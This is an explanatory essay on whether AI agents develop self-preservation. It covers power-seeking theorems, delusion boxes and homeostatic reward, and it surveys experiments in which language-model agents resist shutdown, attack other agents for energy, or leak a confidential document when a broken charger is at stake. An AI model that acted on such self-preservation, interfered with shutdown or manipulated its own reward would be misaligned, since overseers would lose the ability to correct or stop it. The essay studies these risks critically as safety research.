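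Suppose the workshop robot receives a reward of 1 at each step when it sorts a part and 0 at other steps. It expects to sort six parts in its remaining ten steps, so working is worth 6 and immediate death is worth 0. If engineers subtract 1 from every reward, working is worth 6 − 10 = −4, while death is still worth 0.

Subtracting a constant from the reward ordinarily makes no difference to which policy is best in reinforcement learning. A policy that sorts six parts beats one that sorts four by two points, even if the engineers subtract 10 from both totals. But if the agent can be destroyed, the subtractions stop when it is, so the shift can change which policy scores higher.

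The theorems cover only actions that bring certain and immediate death. A robot with positive rewards may still accept some risk, as the delivery example shows. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent has to compare its expected total with zero, which is what it would get from immediate destruction. Suppose engineers want the robot to hurry, so they give it a reward of −1 for every minute it runs and +10 for a delivery that takes 15 minutes. If it has one delivery left and no other way to stop the penalties, finishing the job gives it a total of −5, so it would do better to be destroyed immediately, for example by parking under a crate that is about to fall.

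Designers can avoid this by adding an explicit death state to the robot's model and assigning that state a suitably low reward. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that negative rewards might work as a safety device, because an agent designed to seek death would destroy itself once it was capable enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a fairly safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

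### What "most reward functions" means

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove that survival helps achieve most goals. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model with a finite number of states in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent can see which state it is in. They keep the effects of actions fixed and examine how the optimal policy changes with the reward function, which assigns a number to each state.

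They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best possible value − reward in the current state)

The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front converts the total to reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A terminal state has a power of 1/2, because the agent receives that state's reward forever, and the average reward is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If it can choose any of nine states to stay in, its power is 9/10.

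An average over random rewards depends on how the rewards are chosen, so Turner and colleagues also use a counting argument. Suppose the workshop robot can end up crushed under the crane, parked at bench A or parked at bench B, and will stay there forever. The three places have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so it will go wherever the reward is 3. That is under the crane in two of the six possible arrangements and at one of the benches in the other four, which therefore favour survival.

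The general proof relies on symmetry. Swapping the rewards for the crushed state and bench A turns any arrangement that favours being crushed into one that favours bench A. Each arrangement that favours destruction therefore has its own partner that favours survival, so arrangements favouring destruction can never be the majority. Here they are the minority, because the two arrangements with the reward of 3 at bench B also favour survival and are not part of any such pair.

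Saying that "most reward functions" favour one option over another means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions in this sense, a policy that maximises average reward will not end up in any given terminal state if the agent could instead stay in at least two other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a "game over" state and can do nothing more, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

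Of the four premises, the theorem supports the third, that a disabled agent serves its goal worse. It assumes that the agent knows how it could be destroyed. The delay caused by self-protection doesn't matter in the theorem, because the length of a detour doesn't change an average over an endless future.

The theorem does not conflict with Martin and colleagues' results about negative rewards. In Turner and colleagues' model, the crushed state has its own reward, so subtracting 1 from every state's reward does not change the agent's choices.

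### Counting ways of being crushed

Thorstad objects that the count depends on how shutdown is modelled. He imagines that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, then by the symmetry argument most reward functions favour entering it.

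Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If they accept the result, they must also accept that engineers can prevent agents from resisting shutdown by offering them Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, they can no longer draw conclusions about shutdown by counting states.

The same problem arises when modelling damage. Suppose a crate could crush the workshop robot on any of 20 floor tiles, and a modeller treats each tile as a separate terminal state alongside the two benches. If all 22 states have different rewards, a crushed state has the highest reward in 20 of every 22 ways of assigning them. The robot would still tend to avoid any particular tile, as the theorem requires, but under most reward functions, being crushed somewhere would now be the best outcome. This change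 comes only from how finely the modeller divided the floor, since the robot is as fragile as before.

### Goals that are not random

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent maximises its own reward function, not rearrangements of it. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, if an agent has been trained to accept shutdown, the number of rearrangements that would make it resist is weak evidence of what it will do, or even of how easily its training could have turned out differently. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

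This objection undermines predictions about agents with unknown goals, but not the case for self-protection in the workshop. Engineers reward the robot for sorting or delivering parts, which it can't do if it is crushed. The third premise therefore follows from the robot's actual goal, without a theorem about most goals.

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. If the agent makes a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. The odds are no longer equal if the agent can choose again later. Suppose an agent sees ten prizes, one a day, and can take only one. The best prize is equally likely to be any of the ten, so an agent that knows what is coming will take the first prize only one time in ten and otherwise wait for a better one.

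This preference for later choices can put the agent's life at risk. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. All but one of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, at least if it settles on a complete plan in advance. Similarly, a robot with random desires might drive under the crane to reach a room with many more benches.

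Gallow also finds a bias towards actions with predictable results. If an action could lead to many outcomes, an agent with random desires will probably like some and dislike others, so the action's expected value tends to be moderate. An action with one certain outcome is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow suggests that destroying a novel and disruptive agent might make the future more predictable than protecting it, so this bias might work against survival. The bias towards more choices favours plans to gain power, but the bias towards predictability counts against them. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

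### Survival as a wider range of options

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial reply to Gallow and to the earlier version of Thorstad's objections in Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney represents each situation by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there, without assuming that the agent's goal is a sum of discounted rewards. One situation gives an agent more power than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and more.

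A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it can bring about only one probability distribution over outcomes. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, a surviving agent could produce the same distribution by choosing to do nothing. Survival then never removes an option and usually adds some. He proves that an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options.

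He proves a stronger result for cases where the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction. Suppose that if the robot is destroyed, one bin will be filled, with a probability of 1/3 each for red, blue and green. A working robot could raise the probability for any one bin to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. An agent that preferred red, blue or green would therefore gain from survival. Only an agent that didn't care which bin got filled would have no reason to survive.

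This result supports the third premise for almost any goal, but it doesn't settle how much an agent would give up to survive. Tarsney accepts that most real choices rule out some outcomes while making others possible, so the outcomes available after one option rarely include all those available after another. He also proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. When two options can't be ranked, knowing that most agents would benefit from power doesn't help predict which one an agent will choose. He expects such predictions to work better for agents that have a chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

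Tarsney's framework is also consistent with Gallow's roulette example. He shows that any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a situation that extends its options in every direction. If the bad outcome is destruction, an agent can risk its survival to gain options, which are also the reason it usually protects itself.

### Dangers beyond the horizon

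An agent can know that something will destroy it and still ignore the danger if the destruction comes too late to matter to its goal. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions, or steps, a second. It can work in the main aisle forever for a reward of 1 per step, or drive into a bay where the reward is 1.1 per step. Once inside the bay, it can't leave, and a crate will crush it after 100 steps, or ten seconds.

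With γ = 0.95, the aisle is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The bay is worth

1.1 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.95) ≈ 21.9

so the robot enters the bay, fully aware of what will happen. With γ = 0.999, the aisle is worth 1,000 and the bay only about 105, so the robot stays out. The two robots have the same knowledge and the same rewards at each step, but for the robot with the lower discount factor almost nothing after the first ten seconds counts.

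The discount factor also affects the results of Turner and colleagues. Suppose the robot can drive either under the crane, where a crate will crush it, or into a corridor that leads to benches A and B. Four different rewards can be assigned to the crushed state, the corridor and the two benches in 24 ways. If the robot cares only about its next reward, it compares the crushed state with the corridor, and survival is best in 12 of the 24. If γ is close enough to 1, it compares the crushed state with the better of the two benches, and survival is best in 16.

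Turner and colleagues prove their broad result about shutdown for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor (γ) of 1. They leave the connection to optimal behaviour at slightly lower γ for future work. Some of their other results hold for every discount factor, but only in environments with a stricter kind of symmetry.

A robot's reason to protect itself can also end when its task does. If its only goal is to deliver one part by noon, it has no reason after noon to avoid being hit by a crate. Its designers might still need it intact for the next day's work, in which case they would have to include that work in its goal.

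### Replaceable bodies

The spare robot in the delivery example affects the first robot's choice of route only because the goal counts parts delivered by any robot. If the robot's reward counts only its own deliveries, the spare's nine parts add nothing, and the robot takes the safe route even though fewer parts will probably arrive. Designers can therefore affect how much a robot protects itself by choosing whose work its reward counts.

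A backup makes this distinction less clear. Suppose technicians can load the robot's software and memories into a new chassis in time for it to deliver nine parts. The robot might count those deliveries as its own if it expects to continue in the new chassis, but it would not if it expects its percepts to end with its present computer.

A replacement can even give a robot a reason to seek damage. Suppose the company owns a faster robot that could deliver 12 parts, but will use it only if the present one breaks down. If the present robot's goal is to maximise the number of parts delivered, it would do best to let a crate crush it immediately. This case also violates Tarsney's idealisation that a living agent can always produce the results of its own death by doing nothing. If the robot stood still, the company would leave the faster one in storage.

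Repair serves the robot's present goal only if the robot still pursues that goal afterward. If the technicians also reprogrammed it to polish floors, the parts would stay undelivered. The robot might therefore have more reason to protect its goals than its chassis. Gallow finds some support for this in a simple example, where an agent can either keep its desires and choose freely between two outcomes, or change its desires in a way that commits it to one of them. Keeping them is better if the better of two possibilities beats a third, which has a two-in-three chance of happening if all three values are independent draws from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the wider claim, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The delivery example does not depend on this dispute, because a crate threatens the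 robot's ability to deliver parts, not its goal.

### Trained agents

The proofs are about ideal agents. Turner and colleagues consider optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, while a real robot has a learned policy and may be unable to see a crate overhead. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, partly because reinforcement learning researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He is sceptical of arguments that any sufficiently optimised agent must maximise expected utility.

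In an online exchange involving Elstner, one participant said Turner's theorems show that many agents in a collection of possible agents seek power, which is weaker than showing that a particular agent is likely to. Another participant agreed about Turner's theorems but pointed to work by Victoria Krakovna as more direct support for the claim about individual trained agents. Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorems to trained agents in 2023.

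A trained robot may also protect itself for reasons unrelated to the argument. If thousands of simulated crashes near cranes have lowered its reward, it may steer around cranes out of habit, without any belief about what a crate would do to its computer. Another robot's world model might correctly predict its destruction while its policy, trained where there were no cranes, doesn't use the prediction. Both robots would behave the same whether or not the four premises were true.

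Changing one premise at a time could help tell these cases apart. Suppose a robot takes the safe route, and its engineers then convince it that a spare robot would deliver nine parts if a crate disabled the first one. If the robot protects itself only to get parts delivered, it should switch to the shortcut under the crane. If it keeps to the safe route, it may be following a habit, it may not have considered the spare when choosing, or it may have come to value survival for its own sake.

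## Whether knowledge of vulnerability changes an agent's goals

If the workshop robot keeps avoiding the crane after its engineers have promised it a spare, it may have come to value its own survival. Learning that crates crush computers would not be enough to explain this, because beliefs and goals enter a decision separately. An agent that plans ahead picks the action with the highest

expected value = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

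where P is what the agent believes will happen and U is how much its goal values each outcome. News about the crane changes P, and so perhaps the robot's plans, but not U.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a change in plans. Language models steered a wheeled office robot, and a model would try to drive it down the stairs. Once the researchers told the model that its body had wheels, it began to avoid stairs, although its errands stayed the same. The robot still went over the edge when the model drove closer to photograph the stairs and warn people about them, because the model controlled it poorly.

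Knowledge of vulnerability could also affect the goal itself in two ways. It could add outcomes that the goal wasn't written to cover, such as sorting a part but breaking the camera, so the agent would have to work out what its goal refers to. Or experience of damage could change the agent's utility function, U, until the agent values an intact body for its own sake.

### Fitting an old goal to a new world model

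Designers usually define an agent's goal in terms of the things in its world model. If the agent later adopts a better model, the new model may not contain them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal depends on how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can't tell which states to prefer until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

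De Blanc proposes a method for models with a limited number of hidden states. The method matches each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with probabilities that add up to 1. The value of a new state is then

value of new state = sum over old states of P(old state | new state) × U(old state)

The method chooses the probabilities that give the translation between the two models the smallest total mismatch. To measure the mismatch, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with what the new model predicts directly. It makes the same check in the other direction and also compares the sensor readings that the two models predict.

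His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. The agent wants to stand at the right-hand end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each new end to the same old end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

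Other goals translate less exactly. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. Under the same translation, the second position of the longer corridor has a value of 1, but the middle position has a value of about 0.5, so the agent can now half satisfy its goal, which was impossible in the old model.

A robot that learns its camera can break faces a similar problem, but de Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves open what to do when they change. Suppose the robot's old model has a state in which a part lies in the bin and the camera shows it there. The new model adds a state in which the part lies in the bin but the camera shows only black. The new state resembles the old one in how the bin fills up, but its camera image resembles that of a dark workshop. A method that adds up every mismatch might match the new state to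 either, depending on how many of the robot's readings come from the camera, because it doesn't take into account which resemblance the robot's designers care about.

### Parts seen and parts sorted

Suppose the robot can spend the day at either of two benches. At the bench beside a welder, it can sort 30 parts, but sparks will ruin its camera after the first five. It can sort the other 25 by touch, and a technician will replace the camera overnight. At the other bench, it can sort 12 parts safely. The robot's goal might depend on how many parts it sees land in the right bin, or on how many land there whether or not it sees them.

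| What the robot believes | What its goal counts | Beside the welder | Safe bench | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The welder is harmless | Parts seen | 30 | 12 | Welder |
| The welder is harmless | Parts sorted | 30 | 12 | Welder |
| The welder will ruin the camera | Parts seen | 5 | 12 | Safe bench |
| The welder will ruin the camera | Parts sorted | 30 | 12 | Welder |

While the robot thought the welder was harmless, no one could tell from its choice of bench which of the two goals it had. Even its designers might not have known, since a camera that never fails sees every part the robot sorts. Learning about the sparks changes neither goal, but the robot's choice of bench now depends on which one it has.

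The robot might be unsure which goal its designers meant. If it gives a probability of p to "parts seen", the bench beside the welder is worth

5p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 25p

parts, so the robot should prefer the safe bench only if p is above 0.72.

A robot that chooses a bench by how many parts it will sort also has to estimate how many it will sort after it goes blind. If it expected to put 60% of the remaining parts in the right bin by touch, it would expect to sort 5 + 0.6 × 25 = 20 parts correctly at the bench beside the welder. The safe bench becomes better if the share it expects to sort correctly by touch falls below 28%.

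### Goals about percepts

AIXI's goal is defined in terms of percepts, because its reward is part of what it perceives. De Blanc points out that such a goal never needs translating when the agent's beliefs about the world change, because the possible percepts stay the same. He still finds this unsatisfactory, because designers want an agent to change the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, so the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

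In the welder case, the goal about percepts makes the robot protect its camera. It could equally make the robot seek certain damage. If a blow could freeze the camera's software so that it reported a newly sorted part at every step, a robot whose goal was to see as many sorted parts as possible would seek that blow.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own percepts before they arrive. A reward maximiser can set the box to give it the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box by the time

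P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, this happens once the agent is about 67% sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One is designed to make its observations match a goal and the other to predict its observations correctly, so both gain from replacing real observations with convenient ones. An agent designed to learn as much as possible about its environment would not use the box constantly, because made-up observations would teach it little. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau write them formally.

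Ring and Orseau make the agent vulnerable by placing its program inside the environment, where events can rewrite it. In their simplest case, the environment can replace the agent with one that always takes the same action and sets the box to give no reward. The original agent always sets the box to give a reward of 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the agent's program is intact. The best policy for collecting reward is therefore also the best policy for staying intact. The agent still sees the real world alongside its false reward, so it can watch for threats.

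This agent's goal is reward, both before and after it learns that its program can be overwritten. It stops sorting parts because the box supplies the reward without that work. Since it acts as though survival were its only goal, an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that had come to value its life.

The equivalence holds for an optimal agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour. An agent whose goal concerns its other observations faces a harder choice, because the box's false percepts would also hide real dangers. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent might first make itself safe, by hiding or eliminating threats, and only then use the box.

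Hibbard's remedy is to define an agent's goal over the world as its model represents it, rather than over its percepts. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that this requires an accurate model, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. A robot with such a goal has no reason to fool its own camera, but it can still destroy itself if its model of its body is wrong.

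### How training could turn a means into an end

AIXI's reward-seeking goal is part of its definition, so damage could not change it. But when a robot learns by adjusting a neural network, training changes parameters that may hold both what the robot believes and what it tends to pursue. Training could make self-protection a final goal in at least two ways.

Engineers might put a cost on damage directly, with

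reward = parts delivered − w × damage

In the earlier delivery example, a robot with a spare could expect to deliver 10.6 parts by the route under the crane, where it had a 20% chance of being disabled, and 10 by the safe route. If the reward also subtracts w parts for being disabled, the expected reward for the route under the crane is 10.6 − 0.2w, so the robot prefers the safe route whenever w is above 3. It then delivers fewer parts on average to protect a body that the deliveries no longer depend on. The engineers may have meant w only to stand for the repair bill, but a robot that learns the reward faithfully will treat damage as bad in itself. The intrinsic fear method and the artificial knee with a risk signal both subtract a penalty of this kind during training.

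The same thing could happen without an explicit penalty for damage. Suppose that in every training run, a damaged robot delivered fewer parts. One network might learn to avoid damage only when it would reduce deliveries, and another might learn to avoid it always. Both would behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so the reward could not favour either. They would differ only in a new situation where damage didn't reduce deliveries, such as when a spare was available. Which rule training would produce probably depends on which is easier to learn. The second might be easier because it doesn't require estimating how damage would affect deliveries.

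Engineers could reduce this risk by including spares in some training runs, so that a robot that protected itself needlessly would receive less reward.

The robot's knowledge does not change its goal in either case. The training would have the same effect on a robot that did not know why it stayed away from cranes.

### Building the drive in

Some researchers want machines to value their own condition from the start, and take living bodies as their model. An animal keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water content near certain levels, a process called homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward in terms of this process. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the body's current levels and h₁*, h₂* and so on are the ideal ones, then

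drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = drive before an action − drive after it

Food is rewarding because it reduces the drive. When n > m > 1, it is also more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Suppose a robot's only variable is battery charge, with an ideal level of 100, and that n = 4 and m = 2. The drive is then the square of the shortfall. Gaining ten units of charge brings a reward of 40² − 30² = 700 when the battery is at 60, but 10² − 0² = 100 when it is at 90.

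Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an agent discounts later rewards, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the ideal levels, with later deviations counting for less. The discount is necessary. Suppose one plan takes the battery from 90 to 95 and then to 100, while another lets it fall to 70 before charging it to 100. If reward is the drop in squared distance from 100, the first plan's rewards are 75 and 25, and the second's are −800 and 900. Both add up to 100, so an agent without a discount would have no preference between them. With γ = 0.9, the totals become 97.5 for the first plan and 10 for the second.

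The agent also learns to act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a warning signal. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but over eight days the drop disappeared because the signal alone had begun to trigger a warming response. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that maximised the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

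For a robot built this way, keeping its body in order is a final goal, and learning about a new danger changes only its plans. Such a robot would sort parts only if sorting earned it electricity or repairs. This reverses the usual design, in which a robot keeps itself working so that it can sort parts.

Researchers trying to build intelligent machines often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals those are. They think that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal of self-preservation". According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would need something like feelings to guide it to safety.

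### From mortality to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, think a vulnerable agent would come to care about others as well as itself. They start from the fact that an embodied agent is part of the world and tends to break down unless it acts to prevent it. They infer that such an agent must have a drive to keep itself going.

That inference needs another premise. A robot can be fragile without having a drive to preserve itself, as in the earlier example of an agent with only negative rewards. Animals have this drive because those without it left fewer descendants, but engineers can build and sell a fragile robot that does nothing to protect itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues sometimes write as though any agent with a body must have the drive. Their argument is stronger if it starts with agents that already have it, such as the robots Man and Damasio want to build.

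Christov-Moore and colleagues next argue that an agent that wants to last in an unpredictable world should maximise its empowerment over a long period, so that it keeps many possible futures within reach. This is often good advice, since a robot with two working arms can cope with more surprises than a robot with one. But an agent can also survive with few options. For example, a robot locked in a padded storeroom might last for decades. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow that other objectives might serve in place of empowerment.

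The argument also covers other agents. A technician can increase the number of futures the robot can reach by repairing it, or reduce it by switching the robot off, and agents that cooperate can usually reach more futures than agents that fight. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the technician able to act. Suppose it expects to work for another 100 days if she stays well and 60 if she doesn't. She needs a battery to stay well, and giving it to her would shorten the robot's working life by five days, so the robot gains 35 days by helping her. If a second technician could repair it equally well, it would only lose five days by giving the battery away. The robot has a reason to help someone only while it needs them, so this help is a means to survival and falls short of what most people mean by care.

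When Chen and Chen's agent asks its partner for protection, it chooses the words it expects to prolong its own life the most. A mortal agent that depends on others can therefore learn to influence them without learning to care about them.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that helps others because it is useful could develop real concern for them, because what it treats as part of itself can change. An agent has only imperfect control over its own body, and it learns what belongs to it partly by finding out what it can reliably predict and coordinate with. Another agent that coordinates with it well enough may become part of its model of itself. Its drive to maintain itself would then cover the other agent too.

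Predictability is a poor guide to who needs care. The workshop robot can predict the conveyor belt much better than it can predict a technician, and a technician who is ill or frightened is less predictable than usual. If the robot cared most about what it predicted best, it would put the belt before the technician, and would care less about her when she most needed help. An agent also does not always protect what it counts as part of itself. A robot might sacrifice its gripper to save its computer, and it might sacrifice a person it modelled as an extension of its body in the same way.

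Christov-Moore and colleagues cite two experiments as support for this step. In one, two agents each had to keep their own internal levels in balance to survive. Agents that could observe their partner's condition helped only when their own drive also included the partner's deviation from its ideal levels. In the other, an agent that tried to keep its future as varied as possible gave up some of its own freedom of movement to let a pet move more, but only when the pet's position was part of what the agent tried to vary. In both cases, however, concern for the other agent depended on how the experimenters set up the objective. Vulnerability and a good view of another's condition were not enough to produce it.

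They also expect mortal agents to be careful. An agent that has learned that some changes can't be undone should avoid drastic gambles, including the kind that would be most dangerous in a powerful AI system. But the agent learns what is irreversible for itself, so a robot could be very careful with its own computer and still be careless with a technician's hand. Permanent shutdown is about as irreversible for the agent as an event can be, so the same caution would give it a reason to resist being shut down.

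Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They add that a vulnerable agent may accept correction more readily because it shares some human priorities. This is a reasonable hope, but they offer no experiment comparing the two kinds of agent.

### Language models that can starve

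Researchers can test some of these ideas on language model agents, which have learned a lot about death and damage from text. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a simulated world of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put. Food gives it 50 units, and it dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill each other for energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but did not tell them to survive.

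In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poison zone, and the researchers warned the agent that it would die soon after stepping on the poison. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked, with and without an added statement that they were players in a simulation game, and the share in which they obeyed the order to fetch the treasure.

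| Model | Attacked, ordinary instructions | Attacked, told it was a game | Complied, safe path | Complied, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
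| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts, probably absorbed from human writing. They call the attacks the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in language-model agents.

A single drive to survive does not explain the results well. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials, yet it always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused the poison, but it never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83.3% of its trials. In a separate test with plentiful food, GPT-4o-mini agents used 150 units of energy each time they reproduced, which does not help the parent survive.

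The number of trials also seems to be small. The paper does not report it, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which is consistent with six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary instructions and in one of six when it was told about the game. Even if the added sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

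Refusing to enter the poison may also not show that an agent put survival above its task, because the poison may have killed agents before they reached the treasure. Agents that always complied advanced about seven squares through the poison on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. If the poison did kill them first, an agent whose only goal was the treasure would have had no reason to enter.

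The test with two starving agents avoids this problem because the agents had no task that survival could help them complete. They may have attacked because they preferred survival for its own sake, or because the model was continuing a story about starvation in a familiar way. The second explanation would fit the large drop in GPT-4o's attacks after one sentence about a game. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models form real goals or match patterns in text.

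### A robot with a failing battery

*Butter-Bench* put language models in control of a wheeled robot. Andon Labs, which ran the test, gave six models six kinds of errand, with five trials of each. The best model completed 40% of its trials, while people using the same controls averaged 95%.

In another test, Sharrock and colleagues let the battery run low, made the model believe its charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger if the robot did something improper, such as sending a picture of a confidential document on an employee's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, although it may not have understood the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was.

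Sharrock and colleagues give these as examples and do not report how often they happened or how a fully charged robot behaved. In the exchanges they print, a person only asks the model to go to a colleague's desk and describe what it sees, so a robot with a full battery might have answered the same way. The test shows that the models can leak confidential information, but it can't show that the low battery made them do it.

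An accident during development inspired the test. The charging dock failed while Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot and the battery was at 19%. The model kept receiving the same instruction to dock, and after more than 20 attempts it was writing pages of melodrama, including a mock therapy session and a musical about docking. Newer models did not repeat this; Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

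The outburst is weak evidence of a wish to survive. Docking was the model's assigned task, so it would have had a reason to keep trying even if it didn't care about the battery. The musical also did nothing to get the robot charged. The language model presumably ran on a company's servers, so an empty battery would have stopped the robot but not the model.

### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

The largest experiments on how language models respond to being disabled concern shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog also resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated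 ones.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates why. The researchers built a similar test in which the model had to collect several maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When the model requested its third problem, it received a warning that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even looking around first counted as a failure.

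Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with a shutdown message in 7% of 1,000 trials. When the researchers warned it in advance that it might receive such a message and had to comply, the figure rose to 84%. In the remaining trials, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or at least save its work. The researchers then stated explicitly that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else, and the model complied every time. It still complied every time in another 1,000 trials in which they told it that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model.

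In a separate condition, the researchers used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro again complied in all 1,000 trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 trials, both in this condition and with the clarified instructions. A model with a true resistance rate of 0.3% would have only about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000 trials, so Gemini's true rate in this condition is probably lower.

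Google DeepMind concludes that the models resisted because they had ambiguous instructions and an unfinished task, but it does not rule out a mild preference for survival. It also found signs that Gemini suspected a test, which makes it harder to know whether the model believed the threat. In 89% of the trials in which Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it mentioned in its reasoning that the shutdown might be part of the puzzle.

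A small replication published by BlueDot supports the result for one model. o4-mini bypassed the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's original instructions, and in none with instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's.

Clear instructions do not always stop models from interfering with shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Compliance depended on the instruction's wording and position. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most general instructions. Google DeepMind tested some of Palisade's clarified instructions and agreed that they worked less well than its own.

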